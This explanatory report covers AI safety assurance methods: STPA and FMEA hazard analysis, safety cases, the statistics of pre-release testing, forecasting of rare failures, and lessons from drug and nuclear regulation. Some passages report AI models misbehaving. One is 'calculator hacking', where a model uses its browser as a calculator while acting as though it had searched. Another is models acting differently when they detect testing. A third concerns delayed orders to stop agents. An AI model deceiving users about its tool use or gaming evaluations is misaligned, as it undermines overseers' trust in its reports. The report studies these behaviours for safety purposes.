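STPA has four steps. The team begins by listing the losses it wants to prevent. For the medicine assistant, these include a patient being injured by a medicine and a patient going without a medicine they need. One hazard that could lead to injury is a patient having the assistant's approval for a dose that is unsafe for them. The team turns this hazard into a basic rule that the assistant must not approve such a dose.

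Next, the team draws a diagram of who controls what. In table form, it might look like this:

| In control | Controls | Possible actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The assistant | Change the model, instructions or filter; shut the assistant down | Test results, complaints, samples of conversations |
| Assistant | The advice a patient gets | Approve or reject a dose, ask a question, refer the patient to a pharmacist | What the patient types |
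| Patient | The tablets | Take a dose, wait or stop | The answer, the packet, symptoms |

The team then considers four ways in which each action could be unsafe. For approving a dose, these might be:

- **Not given:** The assistant won't approve a normal dose of heart medicine, so the patient skips it.
- **Wrongly given:** The assistant approves paracetamol for a patient who has already taken the maximum in another product.
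- **Mistimed:** The assistant approves the next dose too soon after the last one.
- **Wrong duration:** The assistant recommends a dose every six hours without saying when to stop, and the patient continues for weeks.

Finally, the team works out how each unsafe action could happen. Suppose a patient with a cold drinks a hot remedy four times a day, and each sachet contains 1,000 milligrams of paracetamol. The patient asks the assistant how much paracetamol to take for a headache, but doesn't mention the remedy because they think of it as cold medicine. The look-up program finds the right label, the model correctly answers that an adult can take up to 1,000 milligrams four times a day, and the filter correctly lets the answer through. The patient follows the advice and, with the remedy, takes 8,000 milligrams a day, twice the maximum.

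The flaw is in the design, which doesn't make the assistant find out what else the patient has taken. No part of the assistant has failed, and it would pass a test that compared its answer with the label. A team using FMEA could also find this flaw if it mapped the patient's steps as well as the software's. STPA leads to it more directly because the team has to consider what information the assistant needs before it approves a dose.

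The scenario leads to checkable requirements. Before approving a painkiller, the assistant must ask what else the patient has taken in the past 24 hours and explain that cold remedies count. If the answer is unclear, it must refer the patient to a pharmacist. The developer must also test whether patients can answer the question, since they may not know what is in their cold remedy. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) notes that each requirement has a clear link to a hazard and a loss, so anyone who later wants to remove the requirement can see why it is there.

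### Arguing that the assistant is safe enough

FMEA and STPA produce lists of things that could go wrong, but someone still has to decide whether the assistant is ready to launch. A safety case sets out the reasons for thinking that it is. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to industries such as energy and transport. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and 1980s, critics in those industries argued that fixed design rules did not encourage companies to assess safety thoroughly. In a safety case, the developer has to explain why its test results mean that the system is safe enough, and reviewers should assume that it isn't until the argument convinces them.

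A short version for the medicine assistant might look like this:

- **Scope:** Adults in one country ask about two over-the-counter painkillers. The assistant uses one fixed version of the model, with the filter switched on.
- **Claim:** Patients who use the assistant are no more likely to take a harmful dose than patients who rely on the packet.
- **Argument:** The developer has found the main ways the assistant could lead to a harmful dose and has a safeguard against each. The safeguards work, and patients understand the answers.
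- **Evidence:** The developer provides its STPA records, a pharmacist's review of them, test results for the safeguards and an experiment with patients.

The safeguards would have to catch many unsafe answers. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) describes a study in which four public chatbots answered 222 medical questions from patients. Depending on the chatbot, 5% to 13% of the answers were unsafe, meaning they could harm someone who acted on them.

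But the argument is weakest where it depends on patients. The same paper describes an experiment by Bean and colleagues in which 1,298 people worked through medical scenarios. Those with help from a language model identified the relevant conditions less accurately than those who used their usual sources of information. The experiment tested recognising illnesses, not choosing doses, but it shows why a developer can't assume that patients will do well because the model does. The medicine assistant's safety case would need its own experiment, including patients taking more than one product.

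The other weak point is the claim that the developer has found the main hazards. A pharmacist's review makes this more believable, but no test can confirm it, because testers can only look for hazards they already have in mind.

Buhl and colleagues also sketch a safety case for a frontier model, based on the claim that the model isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. That argument gets weaker as models improve, and it can't be used for the medicine assistant, because any program that can recommend a dose can recommend the wrong one.

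Critics say safety cases can give false reassurance, because a good one is hard to write and review. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective.

### What the trials found

Researchers who evaluate AI in medicine often don't look closely at how it fails. The review *Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models* found that only six of the studies it covered (20%) analysed failures, and only one examined risks to patients.

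The trials of hazard analysis suggest that this leaves out a lot, because many hazards depend on how people use a system. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applied STPA to a system that warns doctors about sepsis in premature babies, an automatic insulin system and AI image generators. One hazard it identified for the sepsis system was that a doctor might trust an imperfect alert too much, or misread it, and misdiagnose the baby. An audit of the system's accuracy could miss this, because the error rate might be acceptable for a doctor who understood the alerts.

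In *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems*, Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp (2026) studied software that helps doctors diagnose disease and explains its conclusions. They identified 12 unsafe actions and 22 scenarios that could lead to them. Doctors might rely on the software too much, ignore it or misunderstand an explanation.

This led the team to test whether two common methods of explaining the software's diagnoses agree, which measuring diagnostic accuracy would not reveal. They used each method to highlight the areas that had influenced the diagnosis in 40 images of skin lesions. On a scale where 1 means the highlighted areas match completely, the average score was 0.13. A doctor could therefore get a very different explanation of the same diagnosis depending on the method.

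In *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) looked for hazards in a robot they are developing to hold patients with limited upper-body strength in position during breast X-rays, which staff can't do because of the radiation. Working with clinicians and patient representatives, they used STPA and a related method for working out what happens if an action is missing, unneeded, early, late or wrong. Many of the hazards came from people or the robot acting at the wrong moment, or from someone misreading what the robot was doing. The team added requirements to make safety depend less on people's timing.

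A company's organisation can be hazardous too. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) used STPA and two related methods to examine an imaginary frontier AI company whose agents write code. Its safeguards were based on policies that real companies have published. Those policies gave someone the authority to expand an agent's use, but didn't specify who could restrict it. Other hazards involved safeguards that didn't work well enough, such as when an order to stop an agent came too late. Testing the model wouldn't reveal any of these problems. Real companies may have solved some of them without saying so publicly.

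Even safety software can have this kind of flaw. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to AI tools that help engineers carry out hazard analyses. The hazards included sending out a report with unresolved errors and using different model versions for different parts of an analysis without notifying anyone.

Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, analyzed a chat assistant that recommends hiking trails. With help from GPT-4o, they listed 20 groups with a stake in the assistant, 145 possible losses and 1,159 hazards, which they merged into 50. They say that without the analysis they would not have anticipated that the assistant might recommend a trail in dangerous conditions. They also noticed that their plan for monitoring the assistant didn't ensure that anyone would check the results.

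Neither problem sounds hard to predict, which supports the main argument. When a company says nobody could have anticipated a failure, it may be that nobody looked for it systematically.

### Did the analysts find the hazards that matter?

There is almost no evidence on whether these lists match the accidents that happen later. The breast X-ray robot is a prototype, and the AI company is imaginary, so neither has an accident record. Carlucci and colleagues say they have not confirmed that the hazards they identified occur in practice. Hagiwara and colleagues still have to test their design with doctors.

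The closest thing to such a check comes from ordinary software at Google. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes a pilot in which two engineers worked part-time for five months, using STPA to look for reliability problems. Google concluded that doing the analysis earlier "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". That is impressive for so little work, but the incidents had already happened, so hindsight may have influenced the judgement. Google's reliability engineers have since adopted the method, according to an article from the computing association USENIX, and Google reports increasing success in finding problems before they cause outages.

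The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face provides a rough check of the work Carlucci and colleagues published the month before. In one of their scenarios, a company's procedures delay the order to stop an agent until it has already done harm. This resembles what happened at OpenAI, but OpenAI's staff made the wrong decision about the June alert rather than making the right one too slowly. Many accidents could also be described as a company stopping something too late.

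In a better check, one team would use STPA before a system's launch, while another would spend the same amount of time brainstorming with the same information. Researchers would seal both lists of hazards for a year or two, then compare them with the incidents that had occurred. They would also count the predicted hazards that had caused no trouble. Researchers are only starting to do this kind of work. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes the analysis of AI incidents as "nascent", though it cites a 2025 study that compared the risks developers expected with the effects their systems had in use.

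### Products without a full specification

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes that traditional risk assessment assumes engineers can identify most failure modes in advance, so it suits language models poorly unless engineers adapt it. Safety cases have a similar problem. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), Lee, Zhu and colleagues explain that traditional safety cases rely on a precise specification, which AI models lack.

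Khlaaf proposes that developers analyse a defined use of a model instead of everything it can do. When Rismani and colleagues studied an image generator, they found "use of the demo" too vague to analyse, so they narrowed it to creating and publishing a particular piece of work, such as a storyboard for a video. They could then identify what people controlled, including the prompt, the filters and the decision to publish.

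The developer also has to enforce the scope. If the medicine assistant's safety case covers only adults, the assistant must find out whether a question is about a child.

The developer of a general-purpose model can't list every use, but it can analyse its own activities, such as how it tests models, uses agents internally and decides to shut them down. Mylius found in 2025 that frontier companies' safety policies mentioned workshops and discussions with experts but described no systematic method for finding hazards.

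### Products that change after approval

A safety case for one version of an AI system may not apply to the next. The firm responsible for the system may not choose when it changes, because an outside supplier can update the model without notice, as Lee and colleagues point out.

Suppose the medicine assistant's filter finds dangerous doses by looking for a number of milligrams. The old model wrote "2,000 milligrams", but the new one writes "four tablets", so the filter lets the answer through. The filter works as it did before, and the new model may make fewer mistakes, but the assistant has become more dangerous. Rismani and colleagues consider changes that outpace the safeguards a distinctive source of hazards in AI, one that STPA doesn't usually cover because engineers developed it for systems with fixed abilities.

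Developers could repeat the analysis after each change, as aircraft manufacturers do. Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case that allows for a year of expected improvements from better prompts and supporting software, and for some further training. After that, the developer has to write a new one. Lee and colleagues would link the safety case to current test results, so that the developer updates it continually.

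When the filter changes, the medicine assistant's developer could use the STPA records to find every requirement that depends on it and repeat only the tests for those, instead of redoing the whole analysis. The developer would need to know about the change, so its contract with the supplier should require notice of updates or let the developer stay on a fixed version.

Gradual changes are harder to deal with because no single change seems to require a new analysis. At the company Carlucci and colleagues imagined, agents write more and more code while the number of people reviewing it stays the same, and exceptions to the security rules build up. The researchers recommend that companies regularly report figures such as how long staff take to respond to an alert. Since some details could help attackers, the public would see only summaries, and an auditor would see the rest in confidence.

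### Hazards that nobody thinks of

The hazards that all of these methods find depend on who uses them. Carlucci and colleagues say that other analysts with the same documents would plausibly have found different hazards, and Hagiwara and colleagues acknowledge that no hazard analysis can guarantee a complete list. A pharmacist would probably think of the cold remedy, which a team of software engineers might miss.

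Rismani and colleagues suggest having several analysts with different backgrounds work on the same system and compare their lists. Language models can also contribute ideas. Hong and colleagues used one to look for hazards behind all 145 losses, which took a few minutes and cost less than $2. In *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, Nair, Court and colleagues (2026) tried four models as a source of additional failure modes for a radiotherapy planning tool, because FMEA takes a long time and depends heavily on experts' experience. But Carlucci and colleagues, who also used language models, warn that using them can skew which scenarios analysts consider.

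A longer list also leaves the team with more hazards than it can deal with. Hong and colleagues designed safeguards for only three of their 50: poor personalisation, a lack of monitoring, and users' inability to withdraw consent to the use of their data. The danger of sending hikers out in bad conditions wasn't among them. The project was only a demonstration, but a company with a launch date would also have to choose which hazards to address, and might prefer those that are easiest to fix.

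An incomplete hazard analysis can still be useful to a regulator. If a hazard it lists later injures someone, the regulator can see from the analysis that the developer foresaw the hazard and what precautions it took. If the analysis missed the hazard, other developers can add it to theirs. Requiring the analysis would also stop companies from skipping it for fear of lawsuits, though they could still do it badly.

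## Can testing show before release that an AI system is safe enough?

Testing before release can show that an AI system's everyday failures are rare, if the tests resemble real use. Testing alone can't show that a catastrophic failure is rare enough, because that would take far more tests than anyone could run. Newer methods get more information from each test, but most still depend on how well developers can predict what users will do.

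### What a clean result proves

Suppose the developer of the medicine assistant picks 10,000 questions at random from those that patients will ask, and the assistant answers all of them safely. The developer may simply have been lucky. If the assistant's true failure rate is p and the tests are independent of each other, its chance of passing n tests in a row is

(1 − p)^n

To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible, the developer can work out which value of p would produce a clean result only 5% of the time. Taking the natural logarithm of both sides of (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so

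p ≈ 3/n

If an AI assistant passes all n safety tests, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the bound is 3 in 10,000. At a million conversations a day, that could mean up to 300 unsafe answers daily. If the assistant had failed one of the tests, the bound would be about 4.7 in 10,000.

A developer that wants more than 95% confidence has to accept a higher bound. For AI models that made no mistakes in a million runs on school maths problems, *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) gives a bound of 5.3 failures per million, which corresponds to 99.5% confidence in the formula above. A computer can mark a million maths answers, but a pharmacist who spent one minute on each of a million answers about medicines would need about eight years of full-time work.

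Testing alone can't establish very low failure rates. To show that a system fails at most once in a billion hours, the limit for catastrophic failures of aircraft equipment, testers would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still need 34 years. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli concluded that statistical methods can't measure the reliability of software that lives depend on, even when engineers design it to tolerate faults.

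In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. American traffic caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Self-driving cars would therefore have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no more dangerous. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to do this. If the software were updated during that time, some of the earlier miles might no longer count.

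### Tests that don't resemble use

All these figures assume that the tests are a random sample of what users will ask the system to do. In *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026), GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another, so its estimated reliability depended heavily on the assumed share of each kind of task.

Distribution shift can therefore make a correct test result out of date. Suppose the medicine assistant fails on 1% of questions about foreign brands and on 0.01% of other questions. If 1% of questions are about foreign brands, it fails about 2 times in 10,000. If the assistant becomes popular with travellers and that share rises to 20%, it fails about 21 times in 10,000. Even changing a prompt's format without changing its meaning can affect accuracy, by up to 76 percentage points for an older Meta model in a study Zhao cites.

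The tests may also be less independent than they look. If a developer reaches 10,000 tests by asking 100 questions 100 times each, and the model nearly always repeats its answers, the 10,000 tests provide little more information than 100 would. The upper bound on the failure rate is then close to 3 in 100.

Testing a model on randomly sampled prompts doesn't show how it will respond to users who deliberately search for weaknesses. If one prompt in a million gets a model to explain how to make a poison, ordinary users will rarely come across it, but an attacker who finds it can use it repeatedly and post it online. Models may also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

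Developers test for weaknesses by choosing difficult prompts. This is a good way to find and fix faults, but the number of faults found is a poor measure of safety. Zhao illustrates this with a classic study of nine IBM software products, in which about a third of the faults were so obscure that each would cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 of them would prevent one failure every 50 years, while removing a single fault that caused a failure every five years would prevent ten times as many.

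### Replaying real conversations

The most direct way to make tests resemble real use is to build them from real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at OpenAI did this with ChatGPT. They took real conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying information, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. After release, the researchers ran the same checks on real conversations to test their predictions.

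They analysed about 1.3 million conversations. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. OpenAI's older tests use prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before. In the categories where the two approaches could be compared, the method was right 92% of the time and the older tests were right 54% of the time.

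Predicting the exact rate was harder. For GPT-5.4, the method did no better overall than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the previous one. The method's worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of the largest errors to differences between their test environment and the real one. If the two environments had matched perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

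The method also made the tests much harder to recognise. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to distinguish tests from real use, it correctly identified at least 98.9% of conventional tests. It classed 5.4% of real conversations as tests, and a similar share of replayed ones.

Very rare failures are still likely to go unnoticed. If a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a replay of one million has about a 90% chance of missing it. At a million conversations a day, the failure would happen about every ten days. The study also left out companies that build their own products on OpenAI's models, so it provides no direct evidence about products like the medicine assistant. The assistant's developer would need to replay its own users' conversations, which it wouldn't have before its first launch.

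Outside testers have a similar problem, because developers keep their users' conversations private. Williams and colleagues repeated their tests with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average prediction was off by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 with OpenAI's own recent data. That is accurate enough for a regulator to check whether a company's figures are roughly right, at least for ordinary chat. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*, the company now uses the method in its safety review before release.

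### Estimating failures too rare to see

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it might refuse a dangerous request 9,999 times and answer it once. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast failures that hadn't yet appeared in tests. They estimated the probability that each prompt would produce a harmful answer, even for prompts the model had refused every time, and tracked how the highest probabilities rose as they tried more prompts.

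Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a one-in-a-million (10^−6) chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 (10^−4) chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third. Jones and colleagues found that it tends to shrink by roughly the same proportion each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. The chance would then be about 1 in 460 (10^−2.67) for the worst prompt in 10,000 and about 1 in 60 (10^−1.78) for the worst in 100,000. They fitted this pattern to the ten most dangerous prompts in a small test and extended it to a larger number of prompts.

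Researchers tested the forecasting method on several Claude models with prompts asking how to make 19 dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of tests, some starting with only 100 prompts, 72% were that close. The average error in these tests was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been much further off, though mainly for very small probabilities. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

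A forecast accurate to within a factor of ten can show a developer that a problem is likely to appear after release, but it isn't precise enough to show that a system meets a strict limit. Jones and colleagues also drew the small and large sets of prompts from the same source, so they didn't test what happens when users change their behaviour or attackers learn from failed attempts.

Other methods make rare failures more common during the test, then correct the estimate to account for this. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses an altered version of the model that is more likely to give harmful answers. If the altered version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a particular harmful answer, each such answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. This made 500 samples enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, whereas ordinary testing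 with 500 samples would most likely have found no failures.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test for rare failures in stages. The researchers run a set of prompts, keep those with the worst results and try variations on them. If each round keeps the worst tenth, three rounds reach results that only one prompt in 1,000 would produce. They needed as few as 200 runs to estimate how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce extremely long and expensive answers. Because a computer program assembled the prompts from fragments of text, the researchers say their results are useful for comparing models but don't estimate failure rates in real use.

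### Calculating the risk of a disaster

Nuclear engineers can't wait for meltdowns to find out how common they are, so they use probabilistic risk assessment, which breaks an accident into steps and estimates the probability of each. In a made-up example, a cooling pipe bursts once in 1,000 years. If the emergency cooling then fails one time in 100, and its backup also fails one time in 100, the reactor will lose all cooling about once in 10 million years. As with aircraft, the calculation holds only if the backups fail independently.

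*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* dates the first large study of this kind to 1975. The method gained influence after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, in which equipment failures and human errors combined in a way that had been hard to predict with older forms of analysis. Engineers take the probabilities from operating records, tests of parts and expert judgement.

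In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) point out that nobody can divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates. An AI system may also fail in ways its engineers haven't mapped. They therefore ask assessors to trace how a model's abilities could lead to harm and to place each risk in a broad band, such as between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, instead of giving an exact figure. Assessors must also record their evidence and assumptions.

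For misuse, the method multiplies three probabilities: that the model has a dangerous ability, that someone misuses it, and that the misuse causes harm. If an assessor puts these at 50%, 10% and 1%, the total risk is 1 in 2,000. If each estimate could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the true risk could be anywhere from 1 in 54,000 to about 1 in 110, with the first probability capped at 100%. The calculation shows which estimate matters most and gives critics something specific to dispute, but it can't make up for missing data.

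### A certificate with a stated failure rate

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose that regulators require statistical proof before a company may use a high-risk AI system. A public authority would set the highest acceptable failure rate and the conditions in which it applies. The developer would then have to show that the upper bound on its system's failure rate, not just the measured rate, is within that limit. For example, if a system had no failures in 2,000 tests, its measured rate would be zero, but its upper bound would be 1.5 in 1,000 by the rule of three. To meet a limit of 1 in 1,000, it would need 3,000 tests with no failures.

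Levy and Perl illustrate their method with a car's emergency braking system. The developer takes images in which the system recognises a pedestrian, then adds glare, scratches on the lens or electronic noise. Each time, the developer records the confidence score the system gives its most likely wrong answer. If these scores follow a bell curve, the developer can calculate how often the system would choose a wrong answer, even if it never did in the tests. The developer then averages the results over many images and adds a margin for error. An outside tester could repeat all this without seeing inside the model.

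The margin for error is a serious problem in the example, which uses aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours. At 99% confidence, the formula that Levy and Perl use would require about 2.3 billion billion images to reduce the margin to one in a billion, even if every image had a perfect score. For a limit of 1 in 100, about 23,000 images would be enough. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the formula is conservative and could prevent developers from certifying systems that are safe enough. They also haven't used the method to certify a real system.

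Language models are harder to certify than cameras because the method's formal guarantee requires a bell curve, which small changes to text don't always produce. In one test with random typing errors, the estimates were within 0.2 percentage points of the exact answer but weren't formally guaranteed. The certificate doesn't cover deliberate attacks or conditions outside the stated range, and the developer has to repeat the tests after any important update.

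A more modest certificate might already be practical for a language model with a narrow task. Zhao imagines a customer-service assistant that handles billing disputes. A company would accept a given version only if the 95% upper bound on the share of conversations with a serious failure were below 2.5%. About 120 conversations without such a failure would be enough, if they were independent and typical of the company's customers, and if reviewers could reliably recognise serious failures. The medicine assistant would need a much stricter limit, but its developer could follow the same procedure.

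### Setting the limit and proving it

Nuclear regulation shows how a government can state an acceptable risk in numbers. *Affirmative safety* (2024) describes two US goals. One limits the risk of death from reactor accidents to 0.1% of certain other risks that Americans already face. For example, if a person's yearly risk of dying in other accidents is 5 in 10,000, a reactor should add no more than 5 in 10 million. The other is that a reactor's core should suffer damage less than once in 10,000 years. A country with 100 reactors at that limit would expect one such accident per century.

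The first goal compares a new danger with risks that people already live with, which makes the choice easier to debate. The second gives engineers something to calculate. By the rule of three, regulators would need 30,000 years of accident-free operation to confirm from experience alone that the second goal had been met, so they rely on probabilistic risk assessment.

*Affirmative safety* proposes that AI developers should likewise have to prove that they keep major risks below limits set by a regulator. Its example limits include 1 in 100,000 for a global security threat from AI-enabled biological weapons and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. These figures are illustrations, and a real rule would have to specify whether the limits apply to each model, each company or each year. If 50 models each carried a separate risk of 1 in 100,000, the total risk would be about 1 in 2,000.

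The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose the limit for the medicine assistant is 1 unsafe answer in 10,000, and it has given none in 10,000 tests. Its true failure rate could be anywhere from zero to 3 in 10,000. If the regulator had to prove that the assistant was too dangerous, the regulator would fail, and patients could use the assistant. If the developer had to prove that the assistant was safe enough, the developer would need another 20,000 tests without an unsafe answer before launch.

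The developer is usually in a better position to run those tests, since it has the model and the money. But for a risk like biological weapons, perhaps no number of tests would be enough. *Affirmative safety* therefore proposes also accepting evidence about how a model works internally, how the developer trained it, and how well the company could respond to an emergency. In 2024 the paper found no research on the inner workings of models that could meaningfully strengthen a developer's case for safety. A strict burden of proof could therefore amount to a ban on some models, and lawmakers should decide openly whether they want one.

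### Are the numbers just guesses?

Critics can fairly object that nobody knows the probability of a disaster that has never happened. A company could meet a scientific-looking limit of 1 in 100,000 by choosing convenient assumptions. According to *The Role of Risk Modeling*, SUBSAFE, the US Navy's programme for keeping submarines watertight, doesn't accept probabilistic risk assessments as grounds for certification because nobody can verify them. It requires evidence that inspectors can check, such as a demonstration that the hull withstands a given pressure.

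However, a regulator that refuses to name an acceptable risk still accepts one whenever it approves a product. Levy and Perl compare this to setting a speed limit, which means implicitly accepting some road deaths in return for faster travel. Without a stated number, the developer or an individual official decides how much risk is acceptable, and the public can't easily challenge that decision. Submarine engineers also use probabilities when they have no better evidence, for example to assess the fire risk from new lithium-ion batteries.

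The objection is strongest for catastrophes, where a regulator may never learn whether an estimate was right. For these, it makes more sense to use broad bands to decide which dangers to address first, and to base approval on safeguards that inspectors can test. For more common failures, a regulator can compare the developer's prediction with what happens after release. OpenAI's prediction for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21, but because the company had written down a number, it could measure the error and look for the cause.

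## What have advance rules for medicines, nuclear power and cars saved and cost?

Vehicle safety standards have helped save hundreds of thousands of lives in the US. Stricter drug approval has kept ineffective and sometimes dangerous medicines off the market, but it roughly doubled what companies spent to develop each new drug. American nuclear power has a very good safety record, though safety rules are one reason it became so expensive. Each of these findings depends on an estimate of what would have happened without the rules, and some estimates are much more reliable than others.

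### Thalidomide and the 1962 law

The German company Chemie Grünenthal released thalidomide, a sedative, in the late 1950s, and doctors also prescribed it for morning sickness. Companies sold it in 46 countries and advertised it as completely safe, according to *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*. But it caused severe birth defects. *Long-term follow-up of thalidomide embryopathy* cites estimates of more than 10,000 affected children and notes that routine rodent tests had found the drug non-toxic.

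The US mostly escaped the harm caused by thalidomide. A 1938 law required companies to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe, and Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, blocked thalidomide because its testing was inadequate. But companies could hand out unapproved drugs for research with almost no supervision. Seidman reports in *Protection or Overprotection in Drug Regulation?* that more than 2.5 million "experimental" thalidomide tablets went to 1,200 American doctors. About 20,000 patients took the drug, and ten of the women among them had babies with deformities.

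In October 1962 Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris amendments, which required companies to get the FDA's permission before testing a drug on people and to prove in controlled trials that it worked. The paperwork grew. Parke-Davis submitted 430 pages for one drug in 1958 and about 72,000 for another in 1968.

Some critics think the 1962 law did more damage than thalidomide. Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters* quotes an argument by Charles Hooper and David Henderson that the law would have done "little or nothing" to prevent the original disaster, and has caused deaths ever since by reducing the supply of good drugs. They are right that the older safety rule had already kept thalidomide off the American market. But loosely supervised research harmed the ten American babies, and the law restricted that kind of research.

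### Did the law reduce the supply of new drugs?

From 1957 to 1961, American companies introduced 233 new chemical entities, which are compounds that nobody had sold as medicines before. They introduced 93 in the next five years and 76 in the five after that.

The economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known estimate of the law's effect in 1973. He used data from 1948 to 1962 to work out how the number of new drugs had followed demand, then projected that pattern forward to predict how many would have appeared without the law. He attributed the entire shortfall between the predicted and actual numbers to the law.

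Peltzman estimated how much money the law had saved patients by looking at how sales of new drugs changed over four years. If exaggerated claims had led doctors to prescribe useless drugs, sales should have fallen as doctors learned the truth. Sales hardly fell, so Peltzman concluded that there had been little waste to prevent. The law saved consumers about $100 million a year on ineffective drugs, but cost them $300 million to $400 million a year through fewer drugs and less information, and another $50 million through weaker competition.

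The method's obvious weakness is that other things changed at the same time. Thalidomide may have made doctors and companies more cautious regardless of the law. Researchers may have run out of easy discoveries, and better safety tests cost more. The FDA pointed out that the decline had begun before 1962, and argued that the number of important new drugs had stayed about the same.

In *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas compared the US with Britain. British companies faced the same scientific problems and the same shock from thalidomide, but Britain didn't require formal proof that a drug worked until 1971.

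| New drugs per $1 million of research (1963 dollars) | 1960–61 | 1966–70 | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.232 | 0.039 | 5.9-fold |
| United Kingdom | 0.408 | 0.144 | 2.8-fold |

Research became less productive in both countries, but the American decline was about twice as large (5.9 ÷ 2.8 ≈ 2.1). In more detailed versions of the comparison, the law raised the average cost of a new drug by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3. The British figures cover only two years before the law, which makes the baseline less reliable, but Britain also tightened its own safety rules in 1963, which would make the estimate too low. The comparison is much better evidence than Peltzman's projection, and it still shows a large effect.

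The comparison can't show whether the missing drugs would have been any good. Peltzman's data suggested that fewer than 10% of new drugs were ineffective, before or after the law. But the FDA also had to apply the new standard to drugs approved since 1938, and *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency* describes how 180 specialists helped it assess them. By 1984 the FDA had classed 1,051 of 3,443 products, or 31%, as ineffective. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, since the FDA's count included combinations and other versions of existing drugs. Still, patients were probably buying more ineffective drugs than Peltzman thought.

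Another critic, the pharmacologist William Wardell, compared the drugs available in Britain and the US from 1962 to 1971 and concluded that the US had lost more than it gained by being cautious. One of the drugs in this debate was practolol, a heart medicine sold in Britain but not in the US. It seemed to have fewer side effects than the American alternative, but by the mid-1970s British doctors had found that it could seriously damage patients' eyes, and its manufacturer withdrew it from general use.

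But Wardell was right about the delays. Seidman reports that the FDA approved no new cardiovascular drugs between 1968 and 1972, which staff blamed on one official who distrusted drug companies and could block approvals. The FDA then removed some bottlenecks, and in 1974 Wardell told Congress that the agency had improved markedly.

Regulators have a political reason to delay approving drugs. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the 1970s, said that Congress had held countless hearings about drugs the agency shouldn't have approved, but none about its failure to approve one. Patients injured by a bad drug can testify, but nobody can identify the patients who died because a drug was never developed.

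The FDA has since created faster routes for urgent treatments. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* found that more than half of the products approved between 1980 and 2022 used an expedited pathway or had a special designation, such as the one for rare-disease drugs. The accelerated approval of Covid-19 vaccines in 2020 had "unprecedented net benefits", according to *Peltzman Revisited*. Every month of delay would have done great harm by leaving people unprotected during a pandemic.

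### Approval as a source of evidence

Requiring approval delays some drugs, which critics usually focus on, but it also makes companies produce information. *Approval regulation and endogenous consumer confidence* (Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff, 2010) mathematically models a regulator that demands higher quality than the company would choose for itself. In the model, the company has to run more tests to convince the regulator, so doctors and patients can be surer of what they are getting. They then use more of the product and switch to better products more readily.

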